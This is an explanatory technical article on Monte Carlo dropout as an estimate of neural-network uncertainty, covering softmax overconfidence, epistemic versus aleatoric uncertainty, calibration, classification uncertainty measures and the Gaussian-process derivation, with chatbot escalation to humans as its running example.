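# Monte Carlo dropout as an estimate of model uncertainty, and its use in escalating chatbot conversations to humans

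## What model uncertainty is and why a trained network does not report it

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. It runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units on each run, and treats the disagreement between runs as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this approximates Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics in which probabilities describe what someone knows. They suggested passing an input to a human when the uncertainty is high, and gave the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code. Companies that run customer-service chatbots also want to pass uncertain cases to humans, but an ordinary classifier is poorly suited to identifying them.

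Many chatbots contain an intent classifier, a model that assigns each message to one of a fixed list of requests the assistant can handle. In Salesforce's *How to Handle Out-of-Domain Text*, an undated page of product documentation, the list has five entries: Billing, Order Change, Password Help, Sales Opportunity and Shipping Info. A customer writes "what is the weather in los angeles?" None of the five fits. The classifier returns Sales Opportunity with a probability of 0.9987 and spreads the remaining 0.0013 over the other four. (Salesforce shows the failure in order to introduce a variant that returns an empty list for such text.)

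A developer reported the same problem with Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, in a forum thread titled *NLU classifies unseen utterances to a random intent with too high confidence*. The assistant had three intents, one for small talk and two for tasks, and it classified "switch on the light" as small talk with 99% confidence. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) use the term "out-of-scope" for reasonable requests that match none of a system's intents. They regard such requests as inevitable because most users do not know which intents the system supports.

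### What the softmax score measures

Numbers like 0.9987 usually come from a softmax, the last step of most neural classifiers. The network computes one raw score $z_k$ for each intent $k$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Engineers call the largest of these probabilities the classifier's confidence.

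The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so five very low scores give the same probabilities as five very high ones with the same gaps. In the Los Angeles case, a gap of about 7.1 between the scores for Sales Opportunity and Shipping Info produces the ratio that Salesforce prints. The probabilities don't show whether the message resembled any sales enquiry at all. Rudner and Toner (2024) argue in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the model has no way to express "none of the above", because the probabilities must sum to one over the available answers. They argue that adding such an answer is harder than it looks, because developers rarely have data that represent everything that might fall under it. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents* warns users that the confidence score is not a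 true probability of being correct.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the problem with an idealised two-class classifier. In their figure, the training data lie in a band in the middle of the horizontal axis. A solid line shows the single function learned in training, and a shaded area around it shows the uncertainty about that function. They mark a point, x*, far outside the band. Passing the solid line through the softmax puts x* in class 1 with probability 1, whereas passing the whole shaded area through it gives a much less certain prediction.

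Suppose ten functions fit the training data equally well. At x*, six of them score class 1 above class 2 by 8, and four score it below by 8. Each of the six gives class 1 a probability of 0.9997, but the average over all ten is 0.60. Training returns only one function, so a high softmax value doesn't show whether the other functions agree.

For a large family of networks, this is systematic. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. Within that region, the gaps between the raw scores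 generally grow in proportion to the distance from the origin, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as they note, and so are chat messages of limited length, so the theorem does not strictly cover the question about the weather. But it removes any general reason to expect softmax confidence to fall as inputs get stranger.

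### Two kinds of uncertainty

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains even if the right model is known. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and would give the same answer when asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. The uncertainty about the word is model uncertainty because a dictionary would resolve it, whereas no amount of study would resolve the uncertainty about the coin. A single probability doesn't distinguish between the two.

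Bank customers' questions give an example of data uncertainty. In BANKING77, a public set of customer questions sorted into 77 intents, "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labelled as card arrival, but "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labelled as a card delivery estimate. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, list these among probable labelling mistakes. Whether the annotators made a mistake or the two intents overlap, a model that had learned the annotators' habits exactly would still be right to divide its probability between the two labels. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, if we knew the true label probabilities for an input, no epistemic uncertainty would remain for it, however many labels shared the probability.

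The question about the weather in Los Angeles is different because no training message resembles it, so the training data barely constrain its scores. Many settings of the network's weights sort the billing and shipping messages equally well but give widely different scores to the weather question. This variation is model uncertainty. Training returns only one of these settings, so the trained network's scores do not show the variation.

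It can be hard to tell whether a real message is ambiguous or out of scope. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate problems, yet its list of ambiguous bank messages includes "what is the matter?" The paper's method keeps every intent that it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, and it kept more than thirty for this message. One could call the message extremely ambiguous or say that it falls outside the list of intents.

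The common rule that more data reduces model uncertainty but not data uncertainty needs two qualifications. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given description of the input, and asking the customer whether the card is already in the post may remove the ambiguity. Whether more data reduces model uncertainty depends on which data one collects, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small construction. A fair coin is tossed once and kept hidden. Every training example comes from a place A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At another place B, the label always equals the result of the toss. Someone predicting the label at B has exactly one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic because knowing the result would remove it. A single example from B would reveal the result, while a million more from A would leave the uncertainty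 unchanged.

Young splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A chatbot's uncertainty about out-of-scope messages is largely of the second kind. Another ten thousand messages about invoices and parcels may not reduce its uncertainty about the weather question, but a handful of messages from outside the list might.

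Researchers also disagree on the vocabulary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two categories are too few for the concepts they are meant to cover, and that different researchers use them differently. *Position* (2025), a critique of the same dichotomy, gives a sharper example of the conflict, in which a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models that completely contradict each other. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible. The first definition is the relevant one for judging Monte Carlo dropout, which measures disagreement.

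### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that one can write as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{C} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{C}$ the confidence.

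Ordinary training does not guarantee this. It minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising the probabilities. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 on a correct answer cuts the loss from about 0.010 to 0.001. Guo and colleagues offered this as an explanation for the overconfidence they saw in the networks of 2017. Overconfidence can no longer be assumed, however. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident on data similar to their training data. They also found that the standard corrections, which adjust the probabilities after training, help less as inputs become less like the training data, and can eventually make the probabilities less reliable.

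Calibration also holds only relative to a distribution of inputs. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this dependence crucial to the definition. A chatbot that assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 1,000 in-scope messages and gets 990 right is perfectly calibrated at that level. If users also send 50 out-of-scope questions about the weather, and the chatbot gets them all wrong with the same 0.99 confidence, its accuracy at that level falls to 94% even though the classifier has not changed.

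Even perfect calibration would leave the two kinds of uncertainty mixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on little data. The percentage alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is of it. Showing that requires a distribution over possible percentages.

### Averaging over weights

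Bayesian statistics supplies such a distribution by way of the network's weights. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive. Then raise the probability of those settings that predicted the training labels well and lower the probability of those that did not. The result is the posterior. With $\omega$ for the weights, $X$ for the training inputs and $Y$ for their labels, Bayes' rule reads

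$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\; p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

A new message $x^*$ then gets a prediction from every weight setting, and each prediction counts in proportion to the posterior probability of its setting. This average is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\; p(\omega \mid X, Y)\; d\omega$$

This is the invented example of the ten functions on a larger scale. The average is close to each plausible setting's output when the settings agree, and it spreads probability more evenly across the possible outputs when they conflict.

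A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Standard training keeps only a single estimate, the setting at which the posterior peaks (or, without a prior, the one that fits the data best), and ignores the uncertainty around it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence Hein and colleagues described mainly to this omission. A posterior over weights still assumes a fixed architecture, so it leaves out doubt about the choice of model family, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count as epistemic.

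The denominator, $p(Y \mid X)$, is hard to compute. It is a sum over every possible weight setting of how well that setting predicts the training labels, weighted by the setting's prior. Because a network's units are nonlinear, no formula gives this sum. Adding the terms one by one is also infeasible, since ten candidate values for each of 100 weights already make $10^{100}$ combinations, and language classifiers have millions of weights. Bayesian neural networks of realistic size therefore have to use approximations, and Rudner and Toner point out that they then lose the guarantee that the uncertainty is right.

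For some simpler models the average can be computed exactly. The standard example is the Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Suppose a sheet of graph paper has a dozen measured points near the middle, and hundreds of smooth curves that all pass close to them. The curves stay close together among the points and spread out towards the edges of the sheet, where there are no points. The centre of the curves is the prediction, and the width of their spread is the uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. The modeller chooses a covariance function, which determines how closely the values at two inputs move together, and so how quickly the curves spread out. The question about Los Angeles would lie far out towards the edge of the sheet. Gal and Ghahramani's theory connects dropout to a deep Gaussian process, a stack in which each process takes the previous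 one's output as its input.

### Dropout as a training technique

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). On each training pass, each unit is randomly kept on with probability $p$, called the keep probability. Otherwise its output is set to zero for that pass. The dropout rate is $1 - p$. (Labach and colleagues use $p$ for the dropout rate, while Gal and Ghahramani use it for the keep probability.) The original method dropped half of the hidden units, a fifth of the inputs and none of the output units. Because any unit may be dropped on the next pass, the network cannot learn features that work only in combination with a few specific other units.

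Once training ends, engineers normally switch dropout off. They run the full network and multiply each unit's output by the keep probability $p$ to make up for the larger number of active units. A unit with an output of 4 and a keep probability of 0.5 contributed 2 on average during training, so in use it contributes 2 every time. Many software libraries do the scaling during training instead, to the same effect. Switching dropout off is practical because the same message always gets the same answer and one pass is enough.

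The single scaled pass also fails to show model uncertainty because it returns roughly an average over the network's thinned versions, one for each pattern of dropped units. A network with 20 hidden units has $2^{20}$, or about a million, of these versions. With one hidden layer and a softmax, the scaled pass equals the geometric mean of their outputs, renormalised to sum to one. In deeper networks it approximates this mean. If the thinned versions agree closely on one message and vary widely on another, their average can still be the same for both, and the scaled pass then returns the same number. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time and measuring how much the outputs vary.

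## How Monte Carlo dropout produces an uncertainty estimate

A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining for Monte Carlo dropout. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. When a message arrives, draw a mask: a random list of ones and zeros that keeps each unit in the dropout layers on with probability $p$.
3. Run the message through the network with this mask and record the output. This is one stochastic forward pass.
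4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh masks until there are $T$ outputs.
5. Take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty.

The weights stay the same across passes while the mask changes. The network also skips the usual multiplication by $p$, because some units are still dropped on each pass.

Suppose a classifier has two intents, Billing and Shipping, and a last hidden layer of four units with a keep probability of 0.5. For one message, the units add 3, 1, −2 and 1 to the gap between the Billing score and the Shipping score. With dropout off, the network halves the total of 3 to get a gap of 1.5, which gives Billing a probability of 0.82. With dropout on, a pass that keeps only the units that add 3 and 1 gives Billing 0.98, and a pass that keeps only the units that add −2 and 1 gives it 0.27. For another message, each unit adds 0.75. The total and the ordinary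 output are still 3 and 0.82, but no pass can give Billing less than 0.50, so the passes vary much less.

Researchers had already averaged the outputs of multiple passes with dropout turned on to improve predictions. Gal and Ghahramani derived this average from a Bayesian model, which gave them a reason to also use the spread of the outputs as an estimate of uncertainty.

### Mean and variance in regression

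In regression the network predicts a number. Write $f(x^*, \omega_t)$ for the output of pass $t$, where $\omega_t$ stands for the weights that remain after the mask. The predictive mean is

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x^*, \omega_t)$$

and the predictive variance, for a single output, is

$$\text{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x^*, \omega_t)^2 - \bar{y}^2 .$$

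The last two terms together are the sample variance of the passes, which represents model uncertainty. The term $1/\tau$ represents data uncertainty, the noise in the measurements. Its value follows from the weight decay and a prior assumption in the Gaussian process derivation.

If five passes predict delivery times of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 days, the mean is 10 and the sample variance is 0.4. With $\tau = 4$, the noise term adds 0.25, so the total variance is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.8 days. The noise term is the same for every input in this version of the method, so any difference in uncertainty between two parcels comes from the variance across passes.

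The size of the uncertainty estimate means little by itself. Gal and Ghahramani state in the appendix to their paper that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated and that its scale can differ between datasets. They suggest ranking the uncertainty of each new input against that of familiar inputs. For example, a standard deviation of 5 is very high if nearly all other inputs have values between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have values between 10 and 15.

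### Measures for classification

An intent classifier outputs a list of probabilities on each pass, and there are several ways to summarise the $T$ lists. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability of intent $k$ on pass $t$.

The **mean probability** $\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}$ is the prediction. Its largest value across classes serves as a confidence score, like the ordinary softmax score.

The **standard deviation** of $p_{t,k}$ over the passes measures how much the probability of intent $k$ varies from pass to pass. It is zero if every pass gives the same probability, even if each pass spreads probability across several intents.

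The **predictive entropy** measures how evenly the mean probabilities spread over the intents:

$$H = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k$$

Predictive entropy is zero when one intent has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ intents are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, so the maximum is 0.69 nats for two intents and 4.34 nats for the 77 intents of BANKING77. Predictive entropy rises with both model uncertainty and data uncertainty.

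The **mutual information** subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_k p_{t,k} \ln p_{t,k}\right)$$

Mutual information is the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between the passes. It is high when individual passes make confident predictions that contradict each other.

The **variation ratio** is the share of passes that do not predict the most common intent. If each pass predicts its most probable intent, the ratio measures how often the top intent changes between passes. If each pass instead samples an intent from its probabilities, the ratio approaches one minus the largest mean probability as the number of passes grows, so it measures total uncertainty.

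Two messages show how far these measures can diverge. For message A, each of five passes gives Billing 0.6 and Shipping 0.4. For message B, three passes give Billing 0.95 and Shipping 0.05, and the other two give Billing 0.075 and Shipping 0.925.

| Measure | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.43 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
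| Mutual information | 0 | 0.45 nats |
| Variation ratio, votes for top intent | 0 | 0.4 |

The single passes for message B have an average entropy of only 0.23 nats, and subtracting this from the predictive entropy of 0.67 gives a mutual information of 0.45. Message A resembles the bank customer's ambiguous question about a new card, while message B shows the disagreement between passes that we would hope to see for a question about the weather. A chatbot that escalates on predictive entropy treats A and B alike, while one that escalates on mutual information sends only B to a human.

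None of the measures helps if all the passes make the same mistake. If every mask still gives Sales Opportunity a probability of 0.9987 for the weather question, the standard deviation, entropy and mutual information are all close to zero. If every pass instead spreads its probability evenly over the intents, mutual information is zero while predictive entropy is at its maximum.

### A Dirichlet version

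Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, keep the passes but replace the final measure. They treat the lists of probabilities as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Its strength, $S$, determines how tightly the draws cluster around their mean. For the predicted class $c$, with mean probability $\bar{p}_c$ and sample variance $s_c^2$ over the passes, they compute

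$$S = \frac{\bar{p}_c(1-\bar{p}_c)}{s_c^2} - 1, \qquad u = \frac{K}{|S|}$$

and use $u$ as the uncertainty. For message A, the variance is zero, $S$ is infinite and $u$ is zero.

Message B is less stable. The sample variance in their algorithm divides by $T - 1$, which gives $S = 0.045$ and $u \approx 45$. A hundred passes with results in the same proportions would give $u \approx 6.8$, so the formula is a poor choice for very small $T$. Hoblos and colleagues used 100 passes.

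The new measure can also change which messages look uncertain. Suppose the top probabilities of two messages both have a standard deviation of 0.05, but one has a mean of 0.6 and the other a mean of 0.99. With two intents, $u$ is 0.02 for the first message and 0.68 for the second, because the second message's variance is close to a quarter of the maximum possible at that mean. Ranking by $u$ would send the message with the more confident prediction to a human first.

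In Hoblos and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the median of $u$ was 0.33 on ordinary test images and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. Heavy noise cut accuracy to 9.74%, about the same as guessing among ten digits, but raised the median only to 0.53. Noise had a similar effect on passenger data from the *Titanic*, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 62.9% but the median rose only from 0.026 to 0.028. They compared their method with two networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly, but did not compare $u$ with the standard deviation or mutual information of the same passes, so it remains open whether the new formula improves on the older measures.

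### How many passes

The masks are random, so a second set of $T$ passes gives a slightly different answer. The typical error of the mean is the standard deviation of the passes divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. Suppose message B's pattern holds in the long run, with 60% of masks giving Billing a probability of 0.95 and 40% giving it 0.075. The typical error is then 0.19 with 5 passes, 0.10 with 20, 0.04 with 100 and 0.014 with 1,000.

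Small samples also underestimate disagreement. In about 9% of cases, all five passes fall on the same side, and the estimated mutual information is zero. With 20 passes, this happens about once in 27,000 cases. The estimate averages 0.36 nats with five passes and about 0.43 with 20, instead of 0.45. A chatbot with a fixed threshold would therefore escalate too few messages like B if it used only a few passes.

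Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports the error of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With dropout off, the error was 7.95%. Averaging 20 passes was enough for a clear improvement, and by 100 passes the error had settled at 7.71%. These error rates are for the mean prediction, and a stable estimate of the spread may need more passes.

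Increasing the number of passes $T$ reduces only the sampling error. The estimate converges to the spread that the trained network and its dropout layers produce, and that spread depends on how the engineer set them up.

### Dropout rate

An output that adds up ten units, each contributing 1 on average, has a mean of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each surviving unit contributes 1/0.9, and the standard deviation over passes is 1.05. At a rate of 0.5, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 3.16. Doubling every contribution doubles both the mean and the standard deviation. The spread in this example depends on the dropout rate and the size of the output, but not on the number of training examples. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) demonstrates both dependencies in theory and in experiments.

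Training can partly offset the dropout rate's effect on the uncertainty estimate, since the weights adapt to the rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainty estimates at the two rates differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end.

Later results conflict on how much the dropout rate matters. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture it tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even 0.1 performed badly, and the experiments used 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged ten networks at each rate. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the quality of the uncertainty estimates hardly changed up to a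 rate of 0.7, and rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well.

Part of the conflict may come from what the experiments measured. The 2022 comparison used a score that doesn't depend on a threshold and reflects only whether wrong predictions rank as more uncertain than right ones. Doubling every uncertainty wouldn't change that score, but it would change which messages a chatbot escalates if it uses a fixed threshold. Changing the dropout rate therefore requires resetting the threshold, even if the ranking stays the same.

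Many engineers choose the dropout rate by trial. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final network used 12.5%. Choosing the rate by accuracy favors the best predictions, but not necessarily the best uncertainty estimates.

Another approach is to learn the dropout rate during training. A mask of zeros and ones provides no useful gradient for adjusting the rate, so *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces it with values between 0 and 1 that mostly lie near the two ends. Training can then adjust a separate rate for each layer. *Deep Insights*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, applies this method to noisy points along a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer except the input layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.1 and 0.2,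 and the model uncertainty was also lower. A fixed rate does not adapt to the amount of data, and the chapter notes that one would have to retrain with a lower rate as data accumulate.

### Which layers have dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's theory calls for dropout before every layer of weights. If a layer has no dropout, its weights stay the same on every pass, so the passes don't capture any uncertainty about them. In practice, engineers often put dropout only in the last layer because the repeated passes then take much less computation, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021).

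However, with dropout only in the last layer, the earlier layers compute the same features on every pass. If the network maps a question about the weather to the same features as a sales enquiry, the two messages have the same distribution of outputs, and running more passes cannot distinguish them.

Engineers kept dropout out of the earlier layers of image classifiers because it hurt accuracy there. *Uncertainty Quality* attributes the loss of accuracy to the single scaled pass. With dropout in every layer of LeNet, a small image classifier, the scaled pass did badly on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Averaging 50 stochastic passes through the same weights gave the lowest error of the variants compared.

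The input layer is an exception. If the input is a single number and the dropout rate is 0.5, half of the masks delete the entire input, so the thesis experiments set the first layer's rate to zero. In *Concrete Dropout*, where the rates are learned, the input layer's rate fell to essentially zero on every regression dataset.

### Length of training

A network's uncertainty estimates can keep changing after it appears fully trained. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) trained dropout networks on a toy problem. The networks converged after about 500 passes over the training data and showed no overfitting until 10,000, so there was no basis in the loss for choosing a stopping point in between. But the uncertainty maps varied greatly with training length, dropout rate and network size. A company that retrains its chatbot should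 therefore recheck the escalation threshold even if accuracy stays the same.

### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on four kinds of problem. In one, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to extrapolate the curve. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. None reproduced the seasonal cycle beyond the data. At a point far beyond the data, the ordinary network predicted a clearly unreasonable value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout with ReLU units also gave an unreasonable mean, but its uncertainty increased with distance from the data, much like that of a Gaussian process.

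With tanh units, the uncertainty stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The output of tanh units levels off for large inputs, while the output of ReLU units keeps growing. The same procedure on the same data therefore gives a larger or smaller uncertainty estimate depending on the type of unit.

A companion test in the thesis removed parts of a solar irradiance record. The estimated uncertainty rose across the gaps, but *Uncertainty Quality* acknowledges that it was considerably too small. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared the method with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks and found its estimates unreliable.

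The classification experiment is closest to the escalation problem. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet on handwritten digits, applying dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran each version through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the upright digit, the scores for 1 were well above the rest on every pass. For the images in the middle, the scores of several digits overlapped, and the softmax output for a digit could range from almost 0 to almost 1. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that one would expect the model to ask a person for a label in such a case. The experiment used only one rotated digit, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes such a rule would catch or how many correct answers it would needlessly send to a person.

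In the reinforcement-learning test, a simulated agent moved through a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles for reward and avoiding green ones. Its network estimated the value of five possible actions. The standard agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise chose at random. The dropout agent ran one stochastic pass before each move and took the action with the highest value on that pass, so it explored more where the estimates varied more between passes. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard agent. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling random moves.

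The largest comparison covered ten regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer, usually with 50 units. It compared Monte Carlo dropout with an earlier form of variational inference and with probabilistic backpropagation, a method designed to track uncertainty in the weights. The two measures were the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the typical size of the prediction error, and the predictive log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a method assigns to the true value. A higher log-likelihood is better, and both confident errors and needlessly wide predictions lower it.

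| Dataset (examples) | RMSE, probabilistic backpropagation | RMSE, dropout | Log-likelihood, probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing (506) | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy Efficiency (768) | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Protein Structure (45,730) | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics (308) | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

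Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its RMSE was the lowest on seven, tied on two when rounded to two decimals, and higher than that of probabilistic backpropagation on the yacht data. With ten times as much training, its RMSE on the yacht data fell from 1.11 to 0.72. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) later found, in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, that several papers had compared fully trained new methods with dropout networks whose training had stopped early. With equal training, dropout matched or beat methods that had been reported to surpass it.

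These scores are weaker evidence about the spread of the passes than they appear. On the Boston data, Gal and Ghahramani repeated the experiment with a dropout rate of zero, so that all passes were identical. The log-likelihood was −2.59, only 0.02 below that of probabilistic backpropagation. The noise term $1/\tau$, which they had tuned on held-out data, supplied an error bar of constant width. Dropout improved the log-likelihood by 0.13, partly because the predictions were better, with the RMSE falling from 3.07 to 2.97.

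The datasets are also very different from language data. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) criticises the field's standard regression benchmarks for having few input features and favouring methods that do well on tiny networks. Nine of the ten datasets have between 4 and 16 inputs, whereas a language classifier represents each message with hundreds of numbers.

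## Why dropout was linked to deep Gaussian processes

On its own, the spread of a network's outputs across dropout passes shows only how much random masks change the output. Gal and Ghahramani wanted a reason to interpret that spread as model uncertainty. They argued that training with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. If so, each stochastic forward pass uses a sample from an approximate posterior, and the spread of the outputs estimates the spread of the posterior's predictions.

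Gal and Ghahramani also wanted to explain why dropout prevents overfitting. Wager et al. (2013) and Baldi and Sadowski (2013) had described dropout as a kind of penalty on the weights. The Bayesian explanation is that dropout approximately averages over many weight settings, so the result depends less on any one setting that happens to fit the quirks of the training data. Gal and Ghahramani credit Wang and Manning (2013) and Maeda (2014) with initial work on dropout from a Bayesian perspective.

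### Infinitely wide networks

Radford Neal had already linked neural networks to Gaussian processes in 1995, when he showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) explains why. With Gaussian weights, the input to each hidden unit is exactly Gaussian at any width. The unit's output is no longer Gaussian after the non-linearity, but the network's output is a sum of independent contributions, one from each unit. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows.

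The output of a narrow network can be far from Gaussian. For a given input, a ReLU unit without a bias outputs zero in half of all random draws of its weights. A network with one such unit therefore outputs exactly zero half the time, which a Gaussian variable would never do. With ten units, this happens on average once in 1,024 draws.

Lee and colleagues later extended Neal's result to deep networks, as *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) recounts. The infinite limit is also a common starting point for theories of finite networks, as in *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the subject. But Gal and Ghahramani point out that a limit argument does not easily carry properties of the Gaussian process over to a finite network. Neal's result also concerns networks with random weights and does not involve dropout.

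The dropout derivation keeps the number of hidden units finite, although one of its approximations works better when that number is large. Some papers confuse the two results and present the dropout result as a property of infinitely wide networks. Examples are *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) and *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compares uncertainty estimates for classifiers.

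### Random features

The derivation came from work on reducing the computation that Gaussian processes need. Exact inference with $N$ training examples requires inverting an $N \times N$ matrix, which takes on the order of $N^3$ steps, or a trillion for 10,000 examples. Gal and Turner (2015), in *Improving the Gaussian Process Sparse Spectrum Approximation*, replaced the covariance function with a sum of $K$ cosine waves of different frequencies. The faster version of their method takes about $NK^2$ steps, or 100 million for 10,000 examples and 100 waves.

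Earlier methods either tuned the frequencies to fit the data or drew them at random and left them fixed. Both tended to overfit. Gal and Turner instead treated the frequencies as unknowns with a posterior distribution, which they approximated with Gaussian and uniform distributions. To get from there to dropout, Gal and Ghahramani replaced the cosine with the non-linearity of an ordinary network, such as ReLU or tanh, and the Gaussian approximation with a mixture that can switch weights off.

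### From a covariance function to a hidden layer

Start with a network that has one hidden layer. The derivation begins with a Gaussian process whose covariance function is an average over random units:

$$k(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\;\sigma(w^\top x + b)\;\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\;dw\,db$$

Here $\sigma$ is the non-linearity, $w$ is a unit's vector of input weights and $b$ is its bias. The weights have a standard normal distribution. The covariance of two inputs is the product of a random unit's outputs for them, averaged over all possible units. Two inputs that tend to activate the same units have a high covariance, so the process tends to give them similar outputs.

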